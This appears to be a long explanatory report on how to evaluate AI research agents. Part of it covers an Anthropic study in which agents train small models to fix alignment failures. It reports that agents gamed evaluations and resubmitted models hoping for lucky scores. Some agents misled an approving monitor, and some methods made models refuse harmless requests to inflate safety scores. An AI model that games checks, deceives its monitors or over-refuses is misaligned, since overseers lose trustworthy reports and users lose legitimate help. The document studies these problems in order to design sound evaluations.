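In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a different job. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train a small open model to stop one kind of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure. The researchers chose ten such failures. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and each team had up to 48 hours.

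| Problem in April | Change in August |
|---|---|
| Agents had the test questions | Agents submitted a trained model and never received a test example |
| The search used one dataset | The search used three to five benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks, for each failure |
| Test scores guided the search | The agents got no scores from one further benchmark |
| New kinds of cheating kept appearing | AI monitors read the code before each run and the agents' records afterwards |

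On each search benchmark, the researchers measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For example, a rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

The hidden benchmark was stored under a separate user account. The scoring program could read it, but the account that ran the agents did not have permission. Atinafu and Cohen's test of locks inside the program did not include an operating-system lock like this one.

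Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper on its method, covering the reasoning, the data and the settings but no results. The system froze the paper and later posted it with the score, so the agent couldn't change its account of the method after seeing how well it did. One monitor checked the code for forbidden steps, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. Another rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. The papers didn't have to predict any scores, so they were a weaker commitment than the predictions Askarbekuly and colleagues wrote down.

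### Choosing the hidden benchmarks

Chen and colleagues required a hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the search benchmarks, using examples from a different domain or new scenarios. They treat lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie as different mechanisms, for example, so they wouldn't use a test of one to check a fix for the other. This is fair to the method, but it narrows the claim, because a method that passes has reduced lying under pressure and not necessarily other kinds of dishonesty.

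| Failure | Gap closed in the search | New element in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (pursuing a proxy instead of the real goal) | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception (stating what the model knows is false) | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | A model that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unseen type of disguise |
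| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A law left out of the search |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a search benchmark |
| Hallucination (making claims a source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | False premises and repeated pressure |

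The hidden sets for power seeking and privacy came from benchmarks that the agents were also working on. They are closer to a split by source than to a new dataset, and they could share faults with the search data.

On all ten failures, the method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. That result easily passes a sign test, but the untrained model is easy to beat. A standard published method trained for the same 30 minutes would have been a more useful comparison.

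The hidden data was also less isolated from the agents than it looks. Most of the benchmarks are public, the agents could search the web, and Claude may have seen some of them in training. Other agents began each run by writing a survey of the research on that failure, including its standard benchmarks, so the survey could easily have described the hidden one. The test was protected because nobody told the agents which benchmark it used and a monitor read their code.

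### Which result was the real test

The researchers took the top three methods from each search and carried the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark into the later tests. As they point out, this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. The resulting inflation is small: with 200 examples and scores near 80%, it would average at most about 2.4 points. Still, the chosen method's score on the hidden benchmark can't count as a sealed score.

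The final test was an automated audit with a tool called Petri, and no choice depended on its results. One AI model invents a new situation, talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, and tries to draw out the bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

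The size of the improvement varied a lot in the two failures that the researchers examined most closely, using three-turn audits:

| | Gap closed in the search | Audit score, untrained | Audit score, trained | Share of the way to a perfect 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

The two search scores were almost the same, but the trained model still behaved badly on deception in the audit. One possible reason is that all three search scores for deception came from parts of a single benchmark, while those for prompt injection came from two separate benchmarks, but two cases are not enough to tell.

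Much of the search also produced no gain that the audit could detect. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard had an audit score of 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method had already gained 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be little left to learn from the benchmarks, or that such small models may not be able to improve much further. They also think gains may continue, but too slowly to detect by auditing four methods per failure. A custodian could at least stop paying for search hours that don't improve the audit score.

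In an extra run on sycophancy, the researchers let the agents train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The winning method closed 34% of the gap in the search, against 23% for the ordinary run's winner, but under the audit it did worse than the ordinary run's method and barely better than the untrained model. This was a single run, but anyone who had looked only at search scores would have picked the worse method.

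The audit used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and it may share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods. Bansal and Maini found that a model acting as judge can favour a copy trained on its own answers. The ban on training with Claude's answers should have limited this bias, but it wouldn't remove shared blind spots.

The researchers also retrained the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, which makes the retest stronger. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so these results don't establish that the methods would work on a production model.

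### When the agents had only one benchmark

To test whether the search needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had a team work on prompt injection with only one. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The main search had also used two other benchmarks. On one, the method closed 2.0% of the gap, and on the other it did worse than the untrained model (-11.9%).

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, according to a chart in the PDF version of the report. A custodian who relied on that benchmark alone would have passed a method that failed on two others. A method can do well on a single hidden benchmark because that benchmark happens to resemble the search data.

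The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, giving each team a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and each team raised its score on its own benchmark. For each team's winning method, the average change on three scores outside the search was within 0.03 of zero. Those scores were two other jailbreak tests and the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The average hid opposite changes, because one of the three scores rose and two fell for every team.

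In these searches, a method could also score well by making the model refuse more often. Some methods made it refuse so often that it answered only 6% of harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too much had closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. Without a separate count of the harmless requests each model answered, the models that refused too much would have looked the safest.

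### What the capability check could miss

A method can make a model safer by damaging its other skills, so the evaluator also tested every trained model on 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that check whether the model follows detailed instructions. A method failed if its 95% interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

That rule is lenient. With 200 prompts and accuracy near 70%, each interval reaches about 6.4 points either side of the score, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the rule can miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods passed, although all of them lowered the score for following instructions, five by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

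Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell. The ten runs used only five starting models, so some shared a starting score. Counting each model once, all five would fall by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers accept that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the skills are unchanged. Anthropic is less careful in its summary, which describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

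The search itself probably made the problem worse. Agents trying to maximize the safety score have an incentive to give up as much skill as the check allows, so the winners will tend to fall just inside the limit. Something similar happened in a later run on a model with 72 billion parameters, where the winner stayed within the limit on refusing harmless requests by 0.001 on the judge's ten-point scale.

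The same questions could support a more sensitive check. Testing the difference between the two scores directly, instead of requiring that their intervals not overlap, would flag a measured drop as small as about 9 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt, with a correlation of 0.5, would flag a drop as small as about 6.4 points, half the original figure. The custodian should also set a limit on the measured drop, such as three points, because even a small loss can matter to users.

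### People against agents

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. On all seven failures these people worked on, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

Each person had up to eight hours to write down one idea, without seeing a score or being able to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The researchers say this isn't a direct comparison between people and agents. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and people who could test their ideas might have fixed some of those faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, drops the word "reliably"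 from the title and describes the human methods as "one-shot" in the abstract.

The headline figures make the difference look even larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all the human ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at 20%.

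A fairer experiment in the same study compared 30 runs that each began with a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. It was fairer because the agents in both groups could test and revise their methods. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that these agents gained little from an expert's first idea on problems with ready-made benchmarks, though the comparison used only search scores.

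### The 39 flagged methods

After the runs, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

| Kind of attempt | Methods (some fit more than one kind) |
|---|---|
| Submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Writing training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
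| Misleading the monitor that approved proposals | 8 |

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it did so through a lucky score on a repeated run. None became the method the researchers reported. Repeating a run is good practice if the agent reports the average, so a server could remove most of these cases by storing every score for the same model and showing only the average.

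The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor caught. The true rate could be higher, since Luo and colleagues' AI classifier missed some planted faults even with logs and code. An agent can also get the benefit of a repeat by making a trivial change and submitting it as a new method, which would look like normal research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might evade it.

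The redesign's safeguards probably helped prevent the cheating seen in April, since agents can't label test questions they never receive. But we can't conclude that the redesign stopped it, because the agents also ran on a newer model and did a different task, and the April study gives no overall rate to compare with.

### Using the audit as a search score

In a final experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only change the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full production training, closed 72%.

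This time the agent used the Petri audit as its search score, although the main experiments had kept that audit as a held-out check. The 65% is therefore the best result from more than 50 attempts on the audit, and no other test replaced it as a held-out check. The researchers could have tested how much of the gain was real by having a different auditor and judge score the finished model on situations not used in the search.

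The experiment was also a new search on a large model rather than a retest of methods agents had found on small ones. Across the two studies, the April method was the only discovered method that went from small models to production training, and it gained half a point.

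## Why a good sealed score does not confirm an explanation

Suppose the leaf method passes every test described so far. It beats the reference method by 5 points on the sealed photographs and wins on nine of ten new crops. The agent's report attributes the gain to cropping each photograph around its darkest spot, so that the classifier learns from diseased tissue and ignores the rest of the leaf. The scores don't test this mechanism claim. If the agent also doubled the training time in the same version, the longer training alone could have produced the same scores.

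A farmer whose leaf photos resemble the sealed ones can use the method without the explanation, but a researcher who wants to build the next method on the crop needs it, as does anyone trying to predict where the method will stop working.

### Two laws that fit the same data

Two explanations that predict the same results get the same score, so the score can't show which is right. Suppose an agent studies the drag on an object towed through water at 1 to 2 metres per second. The true drag grows as speed to the power 1.8, but the agent reports the familiar square law, with its constant set to match the true drag at 1.5 m/s. The square law then predicts (v/1.5)^0.2 times the true drag at a speed of v m/s.

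| Speed (m/s) | Error of the square law |
|---|---|
| 1 | -7.8% |
| 1.5 | 0% |
| 2 | +5.9% |
| 5 | +27% |
| 10 | +46% |

Suppose a custodian has sealed some readings from the same range of speeds, each with a typical measurement error of 10%. The true law would miss these readings by about 10.0% and the square law by about 10.8%. The square law would pass any reasonable pass mark, and its search and sealed scores would be almost equal. An engineer who used it to design something that moves at 10 m/s would overestimate the drag by nearly half.

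The two laws differ slightly between 1 and 2 m/s, so the custodian could tell them apart by estimating the exponent directly. With 10% errors, about 50 readings spread over that range would give an 80% chance of ruling out an exponent of 2. If the true exponent were 1.95, it would take about 800. The sealed score can't be used to identify the law at any sample size, because it measures only how far off the predictions are.

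Some datasets contain almost no evidence of the true explanation. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) tested an agent that searches for equations on twelve scientific problems. The agent's equations met the accuracy target on all twelve, even on test data from outside the training range. But on one materials problem, neither the agent nor any rival method found the true form of the equation. Its temperature term varies by only 1.2% across the data, too little to identify at the benchmark's tolerance.

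Testing outside the original range helps only if the rival equations make different predictions there. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations, warns that even data from outside that range may not be enough to tell them apart. The next section covers how to choose experiments that distinguish rival equations.

### A gain credited to the wrong change

The problem is harder in machine learning. The two drag laws predict different results at 10 m/s, but the crop and the longer training are two explanations for the same program's gain. Scoring that program on wheat, cassava or anything else gives one number that fits both explanations. A retest on fresh tasks can show that the gain is real and general without showing what caused it.

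Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticize human researchers for papers that propose many changes at once when only one of them produced the improvement, which leaves readers believing that all the changes are necessary. Their main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, who found that better tuning explained a series of gains that earlier papers had credited to complex new network designs. When the designs were tuned equally, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

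Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise papers that present guesses as explanations. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network, said that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", or changes in the distribution of those signals during training. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the paper never specified how to measure these changes, and that later work suggested the explanation may be wrong. Meanwhile, another paper had described the explanation as well known. The technique could be useful whether or not the explanation was right, so good results with it did not expose the explanation's weakness. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to having written similar passages themselves.

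In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 12 hours each to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. In a pilot without sealed test sets, agents had gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. With sealed test sets and a separate agent doing the scoring, auditors flagged no runs, and at least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average.

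The gains were real but came mostly from standard engineering. Opus tuned settings in 56% of the runs that Zhong and colleagues analysed and changed the model's architecture in 44%, while ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare. The agents also misjudged what was new. Across runs, Claude treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, a long-established way of lowering the learning rate during training, as a creative breakthrough. A sealed score can't correct that mistake, because the schedule raises the score whether or not it is new.

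The largest gain, on a benchmark about power flow in electrical grids, came from several changes made together. Opus cut the error by 64.4% after adding a new term to the training objective, raising the weight of another term, and switching to a cosine schedule with a warm-up. When the researchers gave Opus extra instructions encouraging bolder ideas, the reduction rose to 91.0%. This time it trained the network on the physical laws of the grid, then adjusted the network's answer until it nearly satisfied the grid equations. Zhong and colleagues consider this closer to physical reasoning, and it does use knowledge of the problem. But the final adjustment directly reduces the quantity the benchmark measures, so the total score doesn't show how much the new training contributed.

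Some reports of agents' work separate what the agents tried from what helped. *AutoRL* (2026) describes agents that monitor and adjust the reinforcement learning of a language model. The agents explored changes to the learning rule, but the improvements came from tuning, repairs and small refinements to the reward. Of 131 first-round proposals, 110 concerned the training data or how answers were graded. Someone who saw only the better final model might have credited a new learning algorithm.

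### What removing a part shows

Researchers usually trace a gain by ablation, which means removing one part of a method, retraining and rescoring. If the leaf classifier scores 80% with the crop and 79% without it, the crop accounts for about one point of the 5-point gain. Unlike a retest, an ablation changes the program, so the two explanations predict different scores.

Removing parts one at a time can still mislead. In all three invented cases in the table, the full method scores 80% and the version with neither change scores 75%.

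| | Neither change | Crop only | Longer training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training does most of the work | 75% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Either change is enough | 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each change needs the other | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

In the second case, removing either change alone doesn't lower the score, so a reader would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the third, removing either one lowers the score by 5 points, so a reader who added the losses together would get 10 points, when the actual gain was only 5. Running all four versions distinguishes these cases, but the number of versions doubles with every added part. Ten parts require 1,024 versions, and each version needs several training runs.

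Dependencies between design decisions can also make an ablation unfair. If a later step needs a cropped photograph, removing the crop breaks that step too, and the drop in performance looks like evidence for the crop. In *DAGLoop*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have an agent draw a graph of which decisions depend on which, then compare versions with and without each decision while keeping the others it requires. They report substantially better performance on dozens of research tasks, so the comparisons seem to help the search, but a better final method doesn't prove that the agent's reason for each decision was right.

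As in a fresh-task retest, every version needs the same amount of tuning, because settings chosen with the crop in place favour the version that keeps it. Detecting a small effect also takes a large test set. If accuracy is 80% and the two versions' right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5, reliably detecting a one-point loss takes about 12,500 photographs.

An ablation tests only the parts that someone listed. If the agent also switched to a different image library without mentioning it, every version in its table uses the new library, and the gain from it is credited to whichever listed part looks most plausible. The custodian can catch this by comparing the agent's code with the baseline's, file by file, and applying the differences to the baseline one at a time.

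Agents are not yet dependable at planning or interpreting ablations. In *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025), the best language-model system proposed only 45% of the ablations that the original researchers had run, which was below human level. Models newer than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, may do better. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) notes that agents often accept ablation results at face value. In one of its tasks, an agent must use 150 experiment logs to find which configurations are missing from a table and judge whether somebody left them out to make the method look better.

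Another of its tasks includes a draft table in which accuracy is 61.2% with none of the three parts, 66.2% with A, 67.2% with A and B, and 67.7% with all three. The co-author in the task wants the text to say that A provides the largest gain. But the table covers only four of the eight possible combinations, and A was added first. If the parts mostly fix the same errors, adding B or C first might also have gained 5 points.

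Even a perfect ablation could show that the crop adds 5 points without showing why. The crop might direct the classifier to diseased tissue, as the agent says, or it might enlarge the leaf so that small details survive when the program shrinks the photograph. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", and add that understanding can also come from checking robustness or studying a method's errors.

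### Correct results with false physics

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, documents agents that reached a sound-looking result but explained it wrongly. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of photons (particles of light) could distinguish muons from electrons, two kinds of particle that give off light as they pass through ice. They could run a simulator of a single light detector.

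A muon travels in a straight line, and the short stretch of its track that sends light toward the detector produces a sharp burst, followed by later photons. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good way to tell muons from electrons is therefore the share of an event's photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

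Five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 received the question with no hint about what to measure, and none of them chose this quantity. Three computed a similar-sounding one, the share of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of the event's own time range. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, this share clearly separated electrons from muons, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the start. But in the same simulated events, the share of photons arriving within one nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so the muons produced the sharp early burst.

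The agents' measure instead worked largely because it reflected the number of photons in an event. At close range, the median electron event produced 114 photons and the median muon event 14. When there are many photons, a few usually arrive very late and stretch the event's time range, so the first quarter of that range contains most of the light. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons per event, the measure averaged 0.51 for both.

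Eulig points out that this measure passes validation on held-out data at 10 metres. A custodian could have sealed thousands more events at that distance and still found a good score, even though the explanation was false.

In seven of 28 runs, Eulig found that an agent defended a correct result with physics that its own data contradicted or with a rule broader than its evidence supported. Four were among the 20 runs with Opus and three among the eight with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In one Opus run, the background material included a false claim, which the agent rightly tested and rejected. The agent then chose the spread of arrival times as its measure and said that geometry gives muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

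In all seven runs, the agent had access to evidence against its explanation, so a custodian can start by comparing each stated reason with the agent's own tables and logs. Telling the agent to do this is less reliable. When the instructions required a section on what could be wrong, none of the five Opus runs had the fault, but both Gemini runs did. Eulig also proposes testing the stated mechanism under a condition the agent didn't use to justify it, but acknowledges that a wrong mechanism can pass this test too.

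These results show that the fault exists but not how common it is. They come from one simulator and a handful of runs per condition. Only Eulig classified the explanations, though others can recompute the physics from the published data. Eulig accepts that checking results alone is defensible when the conditions of use match those of the test, as they would for the farmer.

### Predicting well with the wrong law

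*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) scores prediction and explanation separately. The study simulates familiar physical systems with altered laws, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. An agent built on Claude Code sees a table of observations with neutral variable names and reports a law. One program uses the reported law to predict unseen data, including a trajectory from a new starting point, and passes the law if the errors are small enough. Another checks whether the reported law matches the hidden one.

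| System | Altered law | Predicted well | Found the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | Speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | Distance to the power -2.3 instead of -2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | Stretch to the power 1.3 instead of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Extra force at large angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In one of the drag runs, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent reported linear drag because it was simpler. The wrong law still passed, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. Chauhan notes that this happens easily with drag, because systems that lose energy can end up on similar paths under different laws. In one pendulum run, the agent reported the textbook law for small swings and had errors below 0.01, although the law failed a check over a wider range of angles.

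The gravity runs had the opposite problem. Four agents found the altered exponent, but three of them failed the prediction test. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the constants built up over several orbits, which is plausible but untested. So a poor sealed score doesn't refute an explanation either. In the leaf project, cropping around the lesion could be a sound idea that scores badly because the agent's code often finds the wrong spot.

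Chauhan's study is unfinished, with 23 of 60 planned trials attempted and 22 graded. Only two graded trials used an unaltered law, so the results can't show that familiarity with textbook physics misled the agents. Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to identify each altered law, so the spring failures may be due to insufficient data. The table omits two more systems, one with a design fault that Chauhan reports and one with a single graded trial. The drag and gravity results still show that an agent can achieve one kind of success without the other.

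A larger study on real data had a similar result. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 118 problems from published research and asked for equations. They scored each equation on held-out data and, separately, on whether it respected the scientific constraints in the source papers. Among 9,279 pairs of equations from different models that differed in fit on the same problem, the better-fitting equation was the more valid one 53.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. On a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting equation contained a resonance (a peak at a particular energy) that doesn't exist.

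The 53.6% figure makes fit and validity look somewhat less related than they are. Huang and colleagues counted a tie in validity as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50%, and many of the differences in fit were small. When the fits differed by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement rose to 66.4%. A much better fit is therefore some evidence for an equation, though the better-fitting equation would still be the less valid one fairly often. A language model judged validity, but it agreed with five experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

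"Finding a law" also needs a definition. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recovering the exact form from choosing a broader family that contains it. In the towing example, the exact form is "drag grows as speed to the power 1.8", and the broader family is "drag grows as some power of speed". An agent can honestly report finding the family and leave a reader thinking it has established the exact form.

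### Interpretations are the least accurate statements

A research agent's report mixes results with interpretation, and evidence from Kosmos suggests that the interpretation needs the most checking. Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes up its findings over runs of up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to check each one without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

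| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

Interpretations scored lowest by a wide margin. The percentages imply only 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues, most of whom work on Kosmos or with its developers, think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Independent evaluators also found that it makes claims that are too strong.

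One of Kosmos's successes has the same weakness. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice that had been cooled, and concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. Its numbers and its main conclusion about recycling closely matched those of the human team that had collected the data. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. That amount can rise because a pathway is making more of the chemical or because something else is using less, so Mitchener and colleagues don't treat Kosmos's rejection of new production as definitive. Measuring more brains in the same way would make the amounts more precise but wouldn't show whether the brains were making new building blocks.

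## Testing an explanation with experiments the agent did not run

An explanation implies results for experiments that nobody has run, including some quite unlike the ones that suggested it. A custodian can withhold those experiments in the same way as photographs. The leaf agent attributes its 5-point gain to a crop that removes distractions, while a rival explanation is that the crop saves small details. The two explanations predict different results for some changes to the photographs:

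| Withheld experiment | If the crop removes distractions | If the crop saves small details |
|---|---|---|
| Black out everything outside the crop, without enlarging what is left | Gain remains | Gain vanishes |
| Train on photographs at full resolution, with and without the crop | Gain remains | Gain vanishes |
| Use diseases that turn the whole leaf yellow | Gain vanishes | Gain vanishes |

Blacking out the background or training at full resolution can distinguish between the two explanations. A gain on the yellowing diseases would count against both, but results on those diseases can't show which explanation is better.

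Testing whether a gain vanishes requires many photographs. With accuracy near 80% and a correlation of 0.5, as in the wheat example, a measured gain of zero on 200 photographs has a 95% interval from -5.5 to 5.5 points, which includes the original gain. On 3,000 photographs, the interval runs from -1.4 to 1.4 points.

### Experiments worth withholding

| Withheld experiment | Example | What it can expose |
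|---|---|---|
| Conditions far from the data | Towing at 10 m/s after readings at 1 to 2 m/s | A formula that fits only nearby |
| An intervention the agent never tried | Removing one of two microbe populations that rise and fall together | A common cause mistaken for an effect of one population on the other |
| A much longer run | Watching the microbes for ten times as long | A slow process, such as a nutrient running out |
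| A case where the effect should vanish | Leaf diseases without spots | A gain that comes from something else |

The custodian can choose among possible experiments by working out what each rival explanation predicts and picking the condition where the predictions differ most relative to the measurement error. For the two drag laws, a single reading at 10 m/s with a 10% error would usually rule out the square law, while doing so between 1 and 2 m/s takes about 50 readings. But very extreme conditions can introduce new effects. At high speed, bubbles may form around the towed object and change the drag in a way that neither law covers, so it's better to go only about as far as needed to separate the rivals.

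### From an explanation to a prediction

1. The agent writes down its explanation, at least one rival, and the limits within which it expects the explanation to hold.
2. The custodian privately chooses experiments that the agent has not run, including some for which the rivals disagree and one where the effect should vanish.
3. The custodian freezes the explanation and turns it into predictions. A formula or program can produce them directly. If the explanation is in words, someone who has read only those words works out what they imply.
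4. The custodian writes down the predictions and a pass mark for each kind of experiment, and publishes a hash of both.
5. The custodian runs the experiments and repeats one of the agent's own, to check that the equipment gives the same result as before.
6. The custodian publishes every result next to the predictions of the agent's explanation and its rivals.

A revised explanation needs a fresh set of withheld experiments, just as a revised method needs fresh tasks.

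The range of conditions an explanation covers matters as much as the explanation. An agent could protect the square law by limiting it to speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, where it works well. That would be an honest summary of the data, but it would make no claim about other speeds.

### Simulated worlds with known laws

We can only check whether such a test tells good explanations from bad ones in cases where the correct explanation is known. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) created 80 such cases in *UNSATZ*, using software to generate the laws of simulated systems, which they call worlds. The worlds cover 20 domains, such as ecology, mechanics and chemical reactions.

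In one ecology world, the agent is told that it can record two populations and change the supply of a nutrient. It isn't told that there are two hidden food stores, each of which feeds one population and is depleted by the other. It has a budget of 243 units for experiments. It can start the populations at different sizes, add to one suddenly, hold one fixed, or spend units to read the level of a hidden store. It then writes the laws as a short program, and a separate fitting program estimates the coefficients. Every agent uses the same fitting program, so a failure usually points to the agent's choice of equations or experiments.

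After the agent submits its last program, the benchmark tests it on experiments the agent never saw. For ordinary dynamical worlds like this one, there are eight runs that start from populations or use inputs outside the usual ranges. Another six involve interventions, some of which the agent couldn't have bought, and three last ten times as long as a standard run. For each group, the error is the typical size of the prediction's misses divided by how much the true signal varies, averaged over the runs and the recorded signals. The program's score is the worst of the three:

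E = max(E_range, E_intervention, E_long)

The program solves the world if E is below 0.1. Errors of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20 would pass if averaged, at 0.093, but the program fails under this rule because of the 0.20. The rule suits a claim about mechanism, since good predictions within the usual range shouldn't make up for a wrong account of what happens under an intervention. For worlds with random behavior, a similar test compares whole distributions of outcomes.

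Nine models tried every world once:

| Model | Solved, of 80 | Ordinary dynamics, of 36 | Dynamics in space, of 12 | Static or causal, of 16 | Random, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
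| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Astra's lead over Fable and Fable's lead over the rest are statistically significant, but the other seven are too close to rank. Astra solved 39 of the 64 worlds without randomness. Conventional equation-finding programs and neural networks, which couldn't choose their own experiments, together solved 14 of them.

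### Enough data, wrong equations

When an explanation fails, the agent may have had too little data or may have misread the data it had. To find out which, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data from each of the 490 failed investigations. In 268 cases (55%), the fitted equations passed the hidden tests. In another 180, they passed only if the fitting started from the true coefficients, and in the remaining 42 the data weren't enough. So at least half of the failed agents already had the data they needed.

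A custodian can do something similar in real research by fitting the best rival explanation to the agent's own data. If the rival passes the withheld experiments, the agent didn't need more data.

Agents often made their explanations worse while improving the fit. DeepSeek revised its model of an ecology world and cut the error on its own data by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. In the revised model, one population grows without bound once it passes a certain size. None of DeepSeek's runs at low nutrient levels reached that size, but a hidden test started well above it. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the last program predicted worse than an earlier one, although only seven investigations went from solved to unsolved this way.

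An agent can also correctly identify which parts of a system influence each other but still be wrong about the form of that influence. In a network of twelve nodes, Astra and DeepSeek both identified all sixteen connections correctly. Astra used curved response functions and had an error of 0.094, while DeepSeek used straight-line functions and had an error of 0.97.

Passing doesn't establish that the explanation is true. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true program and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. Many of these may be other ways of describing almost the same behavior. But Astra solved one ecology world with an error of 0.091 even though its program disagreed with the true one about which population depletes which food store. The score compares only the recorded populations, so a custodian who needs a correct account of the food stores has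 to measure them.

### A related world and a control

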